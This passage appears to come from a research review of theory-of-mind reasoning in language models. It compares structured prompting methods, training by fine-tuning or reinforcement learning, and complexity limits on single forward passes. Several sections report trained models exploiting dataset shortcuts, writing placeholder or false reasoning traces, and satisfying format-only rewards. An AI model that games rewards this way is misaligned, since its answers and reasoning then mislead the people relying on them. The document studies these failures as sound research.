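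RecToM, described in *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), works through the characters in the order the question names them. The model first turns the story into a series of states, each listing facts such as who is in the room and where the object is. For the first character, it removes whatever that character couldn't observe. It fills the gaps by carrying forward the character's last known facts and updating them with any events the character did learn about. The next character's version is then built from this result instead of the original story. After the last character, the model answers a plain question about what is true in the final version.

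To answer what Ben thinks Anna thinks, RecToM would start with Ben's version of the story, in which nobody is at the window. Anna left before the move in that version, so the answer is the tin. For what Anna thinks Ben thinks, it would start with Anna's version and answer the fridge. That answer requires a rule that lets Anna see through the window, but the rules Lei and colleagues give for Hi-ToM depend on who is in the room.

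The table shows their results on 400 Hi-ToM questions, in per cent.

| Model | Step by step | SimToM | TimeToM | RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3 | 91.3 | 87.8 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5 | 90.8 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.0 | 83.8 | 70.3 | 99.5 |

You and colleagues did not reproduce RecToM's near-perfect scores. With Gemini 3 Flash, RecToM scored 67.5% on Hi-ToM, 31 points lower than Lei and colleagues reported. If You and colleagues scored both copies of every question, the conflicting official answers would have limited any consistent method to 88.5%, but that explains little more than a third of the gap. They also adapted the prompts. On HopToM's main questions, RecToM averaged 54.9% across four models, no better than step-by-step prompting at 55.2%. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the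 task description to specify what characters can observe. Rules for this are harder to state for HopToM, because its stories include secret observers, people who are present but not paying attention, and people who misread what they see.

### HopTrace and the cake story

HopTrace, developed by You and colleagues, has the model read the story once and convert it into records of who learned what. A program then answers every question from the records. For the cake story, the records would look like this.

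| Record | Cake's location | Who has access to this information | Whose own belief changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tin | {Anna, Ben} | Anna, Ben |
| 2 | fridge | {Anna} → {Ben} | Anna, Ben |
| 3 | cupboard | {Cara} | Cara |

Everyone within the same braces knows that the others know. The arrow in record 2 means that Anna knows what Ben knows, but Ben doesn't know that she does. Another mark is used for someone who others wrongly believe has received the information.

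To find what one person believes, the program takes the latest record that changed that person's own belief. For a chain of names, it looks for the latest record that covers the whole chain. The first name must be in the leftmost group, and each later name must be in the same group as the one before it or in the next group to the right.

To answer "Where does Ben think Anna thinks it is?", the program starts with the latest record and works backwards. Record 3 doesn't cover the chain because only Cara is in its leftmost group, and record 2 doesn't because its leftmost group contains Anna but not Ben. Record 1 has both of them in one group, so the answer is the tin. For "Where does Anna think Ben thinks it is?", record 2 covers the chain because Anna comes first and the arrow leads to Ben, so the answer is the fridge.

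The program runs a separate search for each prefix of the question. For Ben alone, it finds record 2. The answer comes from the search for the full chain, but running them all lets a reader see which event determined each layer.

You et al. compared HopTrace with the other methods on HopToM's 500 main narrative questions. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy, averaged over GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

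| Order | Step by step | TimeToM | RecToM | HopTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 67.5 | 64.8 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 72.8 |
| 4 | 39.3 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 70.3 |
| 5 | 34.8 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 81.0 |
| All | 55.2 | 55.3 | 54.9 | 76.6 |

HopTrace's advantage starts at third-order questions. Its accuracy also stops falling as questions get deeper, and was higher at fifth order than at second. This makes sense if the program handles the nesting and the remaining errors depend on which records a question needs.

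HopTrace also used far fewer model calls and tokens than the other two structured methods, TimeToM and RecToM. It answered nine questions per story with one call and about 4,200 tokens, while the other two each used more than 30 calls and at least 86,000 tokens to answer five.

HopTrace also helps reasoning models. With thinking on, the four models averaged 83.2% on fourth-order questions when they used HopTrace, compared with 60.5% when they answered in the ordinary way. On fifth-order questions, the averages were 85.8% and 57.9%. Without thinking, HopTrace scored 70.3% at fourth order. The program is the same with and without thinking, so if both runs used the same stories, thinking must have helped the models write more accurate records.

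HopToM gives this method an advantage because its designers planned the stories and checked the answers with the same kind of record that the method uses. Hi-ToM is a more independent test because other researchers built it. HopTrace averaged 84.9% on Hi-ToM, compared with 73.3% for step-by-step prompting. Its best score, 87.6%, may be close to the highest that the conflicting answer key allows.

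### Where the errors arise

To find the source of HopTrace's mistakes, You and colleagues replaced the models' records with correct ones. On 90 questions, nine for each of HopToM's ten story patterns, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%. The answer key follows the same rules as the program, so a perfect score is unsurprising, but it means that every error on those questions came from the records, not from how the program combined them. Qwen3-32B's records, for instance, often left out that one person had secretly observed another, and HopTrace scored only 38.7% overall with that model.

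They also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on all 900 narrative questions. Replacing the ordered groups with a plain list of people lowered the score by 23.5 points. In the cake story, a plain list would make record 2 look like something Anna and Ben watched together, and the program would wrongly answer that Ben thinks Anna believes the cake is in the fridge.

The largest loss, 39.9 points, came from replacing the separate searches with a chain of simpler ones. The chain finds when the first character last updated their own belief, then looks back from there for what the next character believed. In the cake story, this always gets one of the second-order questions wrong. If the second step may reuse record 2, the chain gives the fridge for what Ben thinks Anna thinks. If the second step must use an earlier record, the chain gives the tin for what Anna thinks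 Ben thinks. A model that reasons in prose could easily make the same mistake, because looking up one person's belief and then the next person's seems a natural way to break down a nested question.

In the last ablation, the models wrote the records and then applied the search rules themselves, which lowered scores by 20.4 points on average. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 lost almost nothing, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from about 73% to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash from about 71% to 34.4%. Those two models had scored 36.2% and 34.2% when answering the same questions directly, so the records helped them little without a reliable way to apply the search rules.

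Lei and colleagues ran a similar test of RecToM and found a much smaller effect. When the model, rather than a program, updated the lists of facts, scores on Hi-ToM fell by at most 1.5 points. But each update is a small change to a list, such as moving an object from one container to another, whereas HopTrace's rules require searching the whole history for a record that covers several names. Also, few of Hi-ToM's questions depend on many different events.

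These results are compatible with those from SimpleToM, where models could work out what a character knew but didn't use it, because the two benchmarks test different things. In SimpleToM, the belief is easy to infer but the question doesn't mention it, so the model has to bring it up in its trace. A HopToM question mentions every belief it depends on, but working out who knew about whose knowledge is hard. That difficulty accounts for nearly all the remaining errors GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 make on HopToM's narratives, while the other two models also struggle to apply what they have written.

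### Beyond the location of a cake

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, object that existing methods of this kind are specialised for inferring beliefs. Wagner, Alon and colleagues, in *Mind Your Theory*, raise a related concern. They divide a theory-of-mind task into two steps, first deciding whether mental states matter and how deeply to nest them, then drawing the right inference. They argue that add-on methods tend to overlook the first step. HopTrace fits this description because its program needs a question that already lists whose beliefs to trace, so it couldn't help a model recognise that Mary's ignorance affects whether she will pay.

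Some evidence suggests that set formats can work outside stories about moved objects. RecToM scored between 86% and 98% on belief questions from FANToM's conversations, compared with 69% to 88% for step-by-step prompting. In many of its errors, it treated someone who arrived late and heard only the end of a discussion as knowing all of it. HopTrace did about as well on dialogues and narratives together as on narratives alone. But these questions are still about who had access to a piece of information.

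Thought-tracing is supposed to infer goals as well as beliefs, but on MMToM-QA's goal questions it lowered the scores of all four models that Kim and colleagues tested. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell the most, from 42.9% to 27.6%. Adding a step-by-step prompt after the tracing raised three of the models above their original scores, but none reached the 50% expected from guessing. The low scores are probably due in part to the models' tendency to mistake an object that the person kept seeing for the person's goal.

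There is little evidence on emotions. Saxena and colleagues tested a scaffold that asks the model to consider beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions before it answers. It needs a different instruction for each kind of question. The model is told to prioritise mental states for questions about emotions, who thinks what about whom for nested beliefs, and physical changes for locations. Someone has to classify the question before choosing the instruction, which is easy on a benchmark but not in an ordinary conversation.

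Another difficulty is that real accounts leave a lot out. *Think Twice* includes a trial of SimToM on 30 hand-picked questions from CosmosQA, a benchmark based on real-world writing such as blog posts. In one, the writer wonders why a romantic interest hasn't replied to a message. The story includes little about what the other person knows or wants, so there is nothing to filter out and the model has to fill in that person's perspective. GPT-3.5 correctly suggested, based on a passing mention of studying, that they might be busy with schoolwork. In other cases it invented details, once an entire premise, and then reasoned from them.

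HopTrace's format leaves out uncertainty, degrees of trust and beliefs inferred from indirect cues, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The cake story, for example, leaves open where Anna thinks Ben thinks Anna thinks the cake is. Record 2 has no arrow from Ben back to Anna, so the program falls back on record 1 and answers "the tin", without indicating that this assumes Anna knows Ben never noticed her. Thought-tracing can keep several possibilities open and weight them. But the weights made little difference on belief questions with definite answers, so the tests provide almost no evidence of how well the method would represent uncertainty.

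## Training models to reason about beliefs, with and without a trace

Prompts and fixed formats rely on what a model has already learned. Researchers can also train a model on belief questions, starting from the same weights each time and changing only the training method.

### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with correct answers, making those answers more probable. The answer is usually just a location or an option letter, so the model learns to answer without a reasoning trace.

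In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a program scores them. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its advantage. Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

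Suppose a model writes eight responses to "Where does Ben think Anna thinks the cake is?" Two give the correct answer, the tin, and get a reward of 1. The other six give the fridge and get 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 leaves an advantage of 0.75 for each correct response and −0.25 for each incorrect one. Training then makes everything in the two correct responses more likely, including their traces. Both get the same reward, even though the model might work out what Ben knows in one trace and only note that the story mentions the tin first in the other.

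If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This risk is greater when the model answers without a trace, because its short answers may hardly vary.

### Higher scores and shorter traces

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained each of five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning and a reasoning trace. One of the two 7B models, 7B-1M, accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. The 3,200 training questions came from ExploreToM and from the program that generates Hi-ToM stories, and the Hi-ToM questions went up to third order.

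Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers before training, after reinforcement learning, and after supervised fine-tuning, in that order. The untrained models had a step-by-step prompt.

| Model | New fourth-order questions | Hi-ToM | ToMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8, 85.8, 88.2 | 30.3, 70.8, 81.0 | 29.4, 54.3, 77.8 |
| 1.5B | 25.2, 89.3, 86.2 | 40.7, 79.2, 80.5 | 54.1, 75.9, 76.3 |
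| 3B | 27.5, 88.2, 92.7 | 39.2, 81.2, 87.0 | 47.8, 80.2, 79.6 |
| 7B | 28.8, 82.8, 94.0 | 52.2, 83.3, 87.3 | 54.7, 74.0, 80.9 |
| 7B-1M | 17.8, 94.5, 93.7 | 40.7, 84.5, 86.5 | 54.9, 81.1, 81.1 |

After reinforcement learning, even the smallest model scored far above GPT-4o's 46.2% on the fourth-order questions. But supervised fine-tuning, which involves no trace, did better than reinforcement learning in 18 of 25 comparisons across five models and five test sets. Trained on only 800 questions, the supervised 7B model still answered 88.8% of the fourth-order questions correctly.

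The smaller models also stopped writing much of a trace. The 1.5B model's responses on Hi-ToM became 88% shorter while its score nearly doubled. Lu and colleagues show how the models answered one fourth-order question, "Where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is?" The answer is the red envelope, because Ella left first and the tomato was there when she did. The 7B-1M model worked through when each character left and what they had seen. The 0.5B model also answered correctly, but its whole trace was "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from the instructions.

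The 3B model's traces fell in between. In one ToMi story, Emily moves a pumpkin out of a basket after Ava has left. The model correctly answered that Emily expects Ava to look in the basket, but its reasoning relied partly on the false claim that the story never mentions the pumpkin moving.

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the traces from 0 to 1 for coherence and accuracy about the story. Reinforcement learning raised the 7B-1M model's average from 0.52 to 0.72 and the 3B model's from 0.42 to 0.60. The 3B model's traces improved by this measure even as its responses got shorter. GPT-4.1 was given the correct answer, which may have led it to rate traces that reached that answer more highly. But the ratings did not depend only on the answer, since DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average, 0.83, despite answering only 58.7% of the questions correctly.

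The researchers also added the traces to GPT-4o-mini's prompt. Its score on the fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8% with the 7B-1M model's traces, and to 77.3% when they removed each trace's concluding statement. With the 3B model's traces, it scored 76.2% with the concluding statements and 55.8% without them. This suggests that the larger model's traces contain more useful information, but they may not contain sound reasoning about nested beliefs. In the tomato example, the statement that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope appears three times in the 7B-1M trace before its conclusion. GPT-4o-mini could copy that location and answer correctly without considering the other three people.

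### Better scores on deeper questions

Most of the trained models did better on the fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole, although higher-order questions should be harder. Sarangi and Salam examined this pattern in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), using a Qwen2.5-7B model they had trained with reinforcement learning and a reasoning trace. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on Hi-ToM.

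| Orders in the training data | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (step-by-step prompt) | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| 4 only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model exploited regularities in the stories. A rule that ignores the names in the question could produce the last row. In the simplest Hi-ToM stories, the answer depends only on which of the named characters left first. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so it includes the first person to leave 80% of the time, compared with 60% for third-order questions, 40% for second-order and 20% for first-order.

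A model that always answered with the object's location when the first person left would therefore score at least 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Its actual scores would be somewhat higher, because the object doesn't move at every departure. The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored about 6 to 15 points above each of these figures. Sarangi and Salam did not test this rule, and some Hi-ToM stories are more complicated, but the scores are close enough that the rule is probably part of the explanation.

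The models' gains also failed to carry over to other tests. Training on FANToM raised the model's score on that benchmark's two-option belief questions from 27% to 91.5%. When questions about the same conversations asked for a list of people, the model scored 43.0% before training and 40.9% after. Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions of the model on different combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. These versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, which was not in their training data, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

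### Training on data that passed the audit

Few of the higher-order questions in Hi-ToM and ExploreToM require tracking every layer of belief, as You and colleagues found, so a model trained on them has little need to learn to track nested beliefs. Zhong and colleagues compared training methods on benchmarks that had passed their audit for shortcuts. They included reinforcement learning without a trace, in which the model had to answer immediately.

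The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 models, in per cent. The first four score columns are for the 7B model on OpenToM. Attitude questions ask how a character feels about what someone else did, and count only towards the overall score.

| Training | First order | Second order | Attitude | Overall | 3B model, OpenToM | 7B model, ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 45.7 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 40.6 | 67.5 |
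| Supervised | 95.0 | 77.3 | 65.0 | 83.1 | 77.4 | 87.9 |
| Reinforcement, no trace | 92.7 | 79.0 | 36.0 | 78.7 | 60.1 | 87.1 |
| Reinforcement, trace | 95.0 | 87.7 | 76.0 | 89.1 | 83.0 | 90.0 |

Reinforcement learning with a trace did best on both benchmarks. On OpenToM, the trace made almost no difference on first-order questions but helped a lot on second-order questions. It helped most on questions where the model had to name the exact place one character thinks another believes an object is. The 7B model got 85% of these right after reinforcement learning with a trace, 71% after reinforcement learning without one, and 68% after supervised fine-tuning.

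Zhong and colleagues conclude from the low scores without a trace that reinforcement learning needs written reasoning to work well on theory of mind. But those scores partly reflect a failure of training. The 7B model did no better on attitude questions than before training, but it averaged 85.8% on the other six question types, close to the supervised version's 86.2%. The 3B model barely improved on four of the seven types. Supervised fine-tuning raised its scores on those four by 10 to 35 points, so it could learn to answer them better without a trace. Perhaps its sampled answers were too similar for reinforcement learning to provide a useful signal.

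Comparing the version that wrote a trace with the better of the two that didn't gives a fairer estimate of how much the trace helps. For the 7B model on OpenToM, the gain is six points overall and nearly nine on second-order questions. On ToMATO, the gain is only two points. Still, Qwen3 models not trained on ToMATO lost accuracy there with thinking turned on, so it seems that traces need not be harmful on that benchmark if a model has been trained to write them for such questions.

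The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may also have affected whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning did better. Lu and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for supervised fine-tuning, while Zhong and colleagues used one 20 times higher for reinforcement learning. In both studies, the method with the higher rate generally did better. The best rate depends on the method, so using different rates isn't necessarily unfair, but other settings might narrow or reverse the gap.

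### Performance on new questions

Zhong and colleagues also tested the 7B model on questions unlike those it had trained on. After training only on first-order OpenToM questions, it scored 74.3% on second-order ones with reinforcement learning and a trace, and 65.3% with supervised fine-tuning. When they trained it on all of OpenToM and tested it on ToMATO, reinforcement learning raised its score from 67.5% to 70.4%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 56.8%.

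Another test used GPT-5 to change a detail in each story so that the right answer changed too, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the supervised model's accuracy fell by 17 points and the other model's by 8. The supervised model evidently relied more on story features irrelevant to the answer.

None of these tests included reinforcement learning without a trace, so they can't show whether the advantage came from the trace or from the training method. Lu and colleagues' results on school mathematics don't settle this either. Their 7B model's score fell only from 92.0% to 91.6% after reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning reduced scores to nearly zero. This may be because models that had learned to give only short answers stopped writing out their calculations.

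The traces improved when the training data had no known shortcuts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the traces' logical consistency on OpenToM at 8.3 out of 10 on average, up from 4.2 before training. When Zhong and colleagues removed the final answers and gave the traces to the untrained 7B model, its score rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. Three PhD students reviewed the trained model's errors. In about half of the genuine mistakes, the model had lost track of the right person or object, for instance by treating a second-order question as first-order. In about 15% of errors, the reasoning was correct but the model chose the wrong option.

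### Training on data with shortcuts

When Zhong and colleagues trained the same models on ExploreToM, which had failed their audit, the ranking of the methods reversed. The table shows the 7B model's scores on ExploreToM and on Hi-ToM, which it was not trained on.

| Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement, no trace | 96.1 | 34.0 |
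| Reinforcement, trace | 94.3 | 35.3 |

The three methods are less than two points apart on ExploreToM, so the reversal matters less than the loss of the trace's advantage. All three also made the model worse at Hi-ToM. Sarangi and Salam found a similar drop, from 44.4% to 37.1%, after training on ExploreToM with a trace.

The quality of the traces also fell. Zhong and colleagues write that models trained on shortcut data fail to produce logically sound traces 90% of the time. Their detailed results instead report an average rating for logical consistency, which fell from 4.5 out of 10 before training to 1.0 after. The same traces scored 9.8 for faithfulness to the story and 8.2 for efficiency, which Zhong and colleagues explain by noting that a model using a shortcut needs few words and doesn't need to invent facts. Many of the traces may therefore have contained hardly any reasoning, much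 like those of Lu and colleagues' smallest models.

Shortcuts in the data don't always have this effect. Lu and colleagues also trained on ExploreToM, together with Hi-ToM stories, and their 7B-1M model's traces improved. They used a much lower learning rate, left out ExploreToM's yes/no questions and had a different model judge the traces, so it isn't clear why the results differ. A reward for correct answers encourages good reasoning only to the extent that good reasoning produces more right answers than the alternatives, and on data with shortcuts it may not.

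### Changing what the reward covers

Researchers can reward models for producing a particular kind of trace as well as for answering correctly. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) had models write a single if-then rule before answering. For the story in which a coworker swaps Noor's oat milk, the rule might be that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. The table shows average accuracy (%) for five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on BigToM, Hi-ToM, ToMi and the simplest location questions from OpenToM.

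| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Supervised, answer only | 66.7 |
| Supervised, rule and answer | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement, free trace | 67.0 |
| Reinforcement, rule | 74.2 |

When both methods used the same learning rate, reinforcement learning with a free-form reasoning trace did no better than supervised fine-tuning on answers. Training models to imitate written rules made them worse, so including a written step is not enough by itself to improve performance.

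The advantage of rules in reinforcement learning may come partly from earlier practice. Before that training, the models that used rules practised the format on up to 100 examples per benchmark, with rules written by GPT-5-mini, while the models that used free traces did not practise. Without this practice, the models that used rules scored only 0.8 points higher than those that used free traces.

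The reward checked whether a rule contained the word "if", but not whether it made sense. The 0.5B model answered one ToMi question correctly after writing "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket." When Oh and colleagues gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini, rules from the two smallest models lowered its accuracy, while rules from larger models generally raised it.

In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) rewarded the content of the reasoning more directly. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 700 difficult questions. They rewarded one version for its format and for the right answer. They also rewarded another version for moving from social cues to mental states to goals before answering, getting each step right, and avoiding repetition and excessive length. Language models judged the order and content of the steps.

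On Hi-ToM, the 8B model scored 62.3% with the simpler reward and 70.8% with the full one. On ToMBench, the scores were nearly the same, at 68.5% and 68.8%. People also checked the reasoning on 80 questions, which provides some evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. They found that the version rewarded only for answers often got more final answers right than intermediate steps.

Rewarding only answers and format also raised the 8B model's score on SimpleToM, which was not in the training data, from 61.8% to 94.3%. This gain is hard to interpret, as are the gains from Gu and colleagues' reminders. Some of the training questions were about people who miss a change, so the model may have learned to use what a character knows, or just to assume more often that people don't know things.

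Larger models might benefit more from writing a trace, but there is little evidence on this. *ZenGen* (2026) reports gains for models with 27 and 32 billion parameters from a combination of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Comparing the trained models with the originals doesn't isolate the effect of the trace. The largest model in Oh and colleagues' comparison had 14 billion parameters. With a free trace and reinforcement learning, it beat its supervised counterpart by nine points on Hi-ToM but was slightly behind on the other three benchmarks. The Hi-ToM test had only 180 questions, so chance could account for much of that lead.

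## How much sequential work fits into one forward pass

After supervised fine-tuning, even the smallest model tested by Lu and colleagues answered most fourth-order questions without writing a reasoning trace, so it had to do all its computation in the forward passes that produced the answer. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so one pass can do a lot of independent work, but the fixed number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another.

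### What fixed depth allows

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that operate on zeros and ones. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many steps must happen one after another.

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow only as fast as some power of the input length, and each gate can count, for example by outputting 1 when at least three of its inputs are 1. In the class NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. The class P contains every problem that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input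 length. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, which lies inside P.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth with counting gates. Such circuits can compute the weighted averages that attention takes over the tokens, and because the number of layers doesn't grow with the input, the circuit for the whole network also has fixed depth. The proof assumes that the number of bits per value grows only logarithmically with input length, which is enough to identify any position in the text. David Chiang extended the result in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) to far higher precision than practical systems use.

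A reasoning trace can get around this limit because every token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that written steps let fixed-depth transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't. Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a trace of *T* tokens is enough to simulate any circuit with *T* gates.

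*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that what a transformer can compute depends on the length of its trace. The table gives the main results for an input of *n* tokens, drawn partly from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The kind of attention assumed differs slightly between rows.

| Length of trace | What the transformer can solve |
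|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything solvable in about *n* steps, and nothing that needs much more than *n*² |
| Any power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that lengthening the trace keeps expanding the range of solvable problems. For any reasonable length *r*(*n*) of at least *n*, and any ε > 0, some problems are solvable with a trace of length *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) but not with one of length *r*(*n*). A direct answer has the shortest possible output, so some problems require a trace. But the theorem doesn't establish whether any particular problem, such as a question about beliefs, is one of them.

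### An assumption still unproved

Theorists usually assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes when they show that a particular problem doesn't fit into one pass. If the classes are different, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the hardest problems in NC¹ in one pass. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a separation of this kind, between constant and logarithmic depth, as widely believed but unproven.

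The assumption appears to have remained unproved in early December 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even the question of whether TC⁰ equals P as open. In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) described strong lower bounds for depth-two threshold circuits as a major open problem. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, whose posts appear alongside Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), wrote that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

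Some limits on transformers assume that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, and even widely used assumptions can turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, on which researchers had based many hardness results since 1999, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The limits on transformers don't rest on that hypothesis.

The limits also concern only exact solutions and apply only once the input is long enough, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. A transformer might still solve every short instance of a problem that it can't solve in general.

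### Finding the last event Ben saw

To answer a first-order question such as "Where does Ben think the cake is?", a model can look for the latest move that Ben knows about. Earlier moves don't matter, because each move states the cake's new location. Attention is well suited to this kind of search. Suppose the story has *n* events, and *m*ⱼ is 1 if Ben knows about event *j* and 0 if he doesn't. An attention head could give each event the score

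*s*ⱼ = *C* × (*m*ⱼ + *j* / 2*n*)

where *C* is a large constant. The first term favours events that Ben knows about, and the second breaks ties in favour of later ones. For a second-order question, *m*ⱼ instead records whether Ben thinks Anna knows about the event. The table shows the scores for the cake story before multiplication by *C*.

| Event | Where does Ben think it is? | Where does Ben think Anna thinks it is? |
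|---|---|---|
| 1. Both see the cake in the tin | 1 + 0.17 = **1.17** | 1 + 0.17 = **1.17** |
| 2. Ben moves it to the fridge | 1 + 0.33 = **1.33** | 0 + 0.33 = **0.33** |
| 3. Cara moves it to the cupboard | 0 + 0.50 = **0.50** | 0 + 0.50 = **0.50** |

The fridge scores highest for the first question and the tin for the second, and both are correct. Attention turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so if *C* is 50, the fridge event gets more than 99.9% of the weight on the first question. The gap between neighbouring events shrinks in longer stories, so *C* has to grow, but the theorems allow enough precision for this.

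The model also has to work out each *m*ⱼ. In a story where people see everything that happens while they are in the room, it can do this for all the events at once by finding Ben's most recent arrival or departure before each one. Separate attention heads can do the same for other characters. A second search then finds the latest event that counts, so a story with 10,000 events needs no more rounds than one with ten.

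Nested questions add conditions but don't necessarily require more searches. In these simple stories, the answer to a question naming four people is where the object was put in the last move that all four witnessed together. If someone watches secretly, answering also requires checking who knows what the others know. If the number of nested beliefs has a fixed maximum and the story states who noticed whom, the number of checks that depend on earlier checks doesn't have to grow with the story's length.

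This argument is derived from general facts about attention and is not a published theorem about belief stories. It implies that the known limits on transformers don't prove that ordinary false-belief stories need a trace. The proofs about written steps use the same kind of search. To show that a transformer can simulate a computer, theorists have it find the latest step at which the machine visited a given memory location, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain.

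The derivation shows only that suitable weights could exist, not that any real model has them. When models answer directly, their accuracy drops sharply on HopToM's deeper questions. This could be because training didn't produce the right mechanism, even if one could fit into a single pass.

### Following a cake through swaps

Now suppose the cake is in box A, one of five identical closed boxes, and Anna repeatedly swaps the contents of two boxes while Ben watches.

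| Swap | Cake's location afterwards |
|---|---|
| A and B | B |
| C and D | B |
| B and E | E |
| A and E | A |

The cake's final location depends on the earlier swaps too, so finding the last one isn't enough. The last swap puts the cake in A only because the earlier ones left it in E. If Anna had skipped the first swap, the cake would have ended up in E. In the kitchen story, by contrast, once Ben puts the cake in the fridge, its earlier location no longer matters.

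The model could process some swaps in parallel, because any two successive swaps combine into one rearrangement, or permutation, of the boxes. It could combine the first and second swaps while combining the third and fourth, then combine the results in later rounds. This takes six rounds for 64 swaps and ten for 1,024. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it eventually exceeds any fixed number of layers.

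Probably no cleverer method works in a fixed number of rounds. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, note that composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. A fixed-depth circuit that solved it for every length would make TC⁰ equal to NC¹. Fixed-depth methods do exist for four boxes or fewer. In experiments by Li and colleagues, models that composed permutations without written steps mostly scored around 20%, no better than chance with five options.

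A trace makes the task easy because the model can write down where the cake is after each swap. Each new note depends only on the previous note and the next swap, so a trace whose length is proportional to the number of swaps is enough.

If Ben leaves partway through, the model must follow the swaps up to that point to answer a question about his belief. Tracking the cake is the difficult part, and Ben's false belief only changes where the model stops. Stories like Sally-Anne normally avoid this difficulty by naming the object's new location at every move. Even if all 26 lines of an average Hi-ToM story were swaps, five rounds of combining them in pairs would be enough. Large models have dozens of layers, so theory alone can't show that a trace is necessary for stories of that length.

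### When training doesn't find the solution

Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of real transformers. In one of their tasks, *k*-hop induction, the model finds an earlier occurrence of a symbol, reads the symbol that followed it, and repeats the search from there. Of the six theories that cover this task, five predict that a transformer can do it for any fixed number of searches.

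Small four-layer transformers trained on the task learned to do one search at every input length tested, up to 256. They learned to do two searches only at length eight, the shortest tested, and never learned to do three. So a fixed number of dependent searches can be hard for a transformer to learn even when it could do them in theory.

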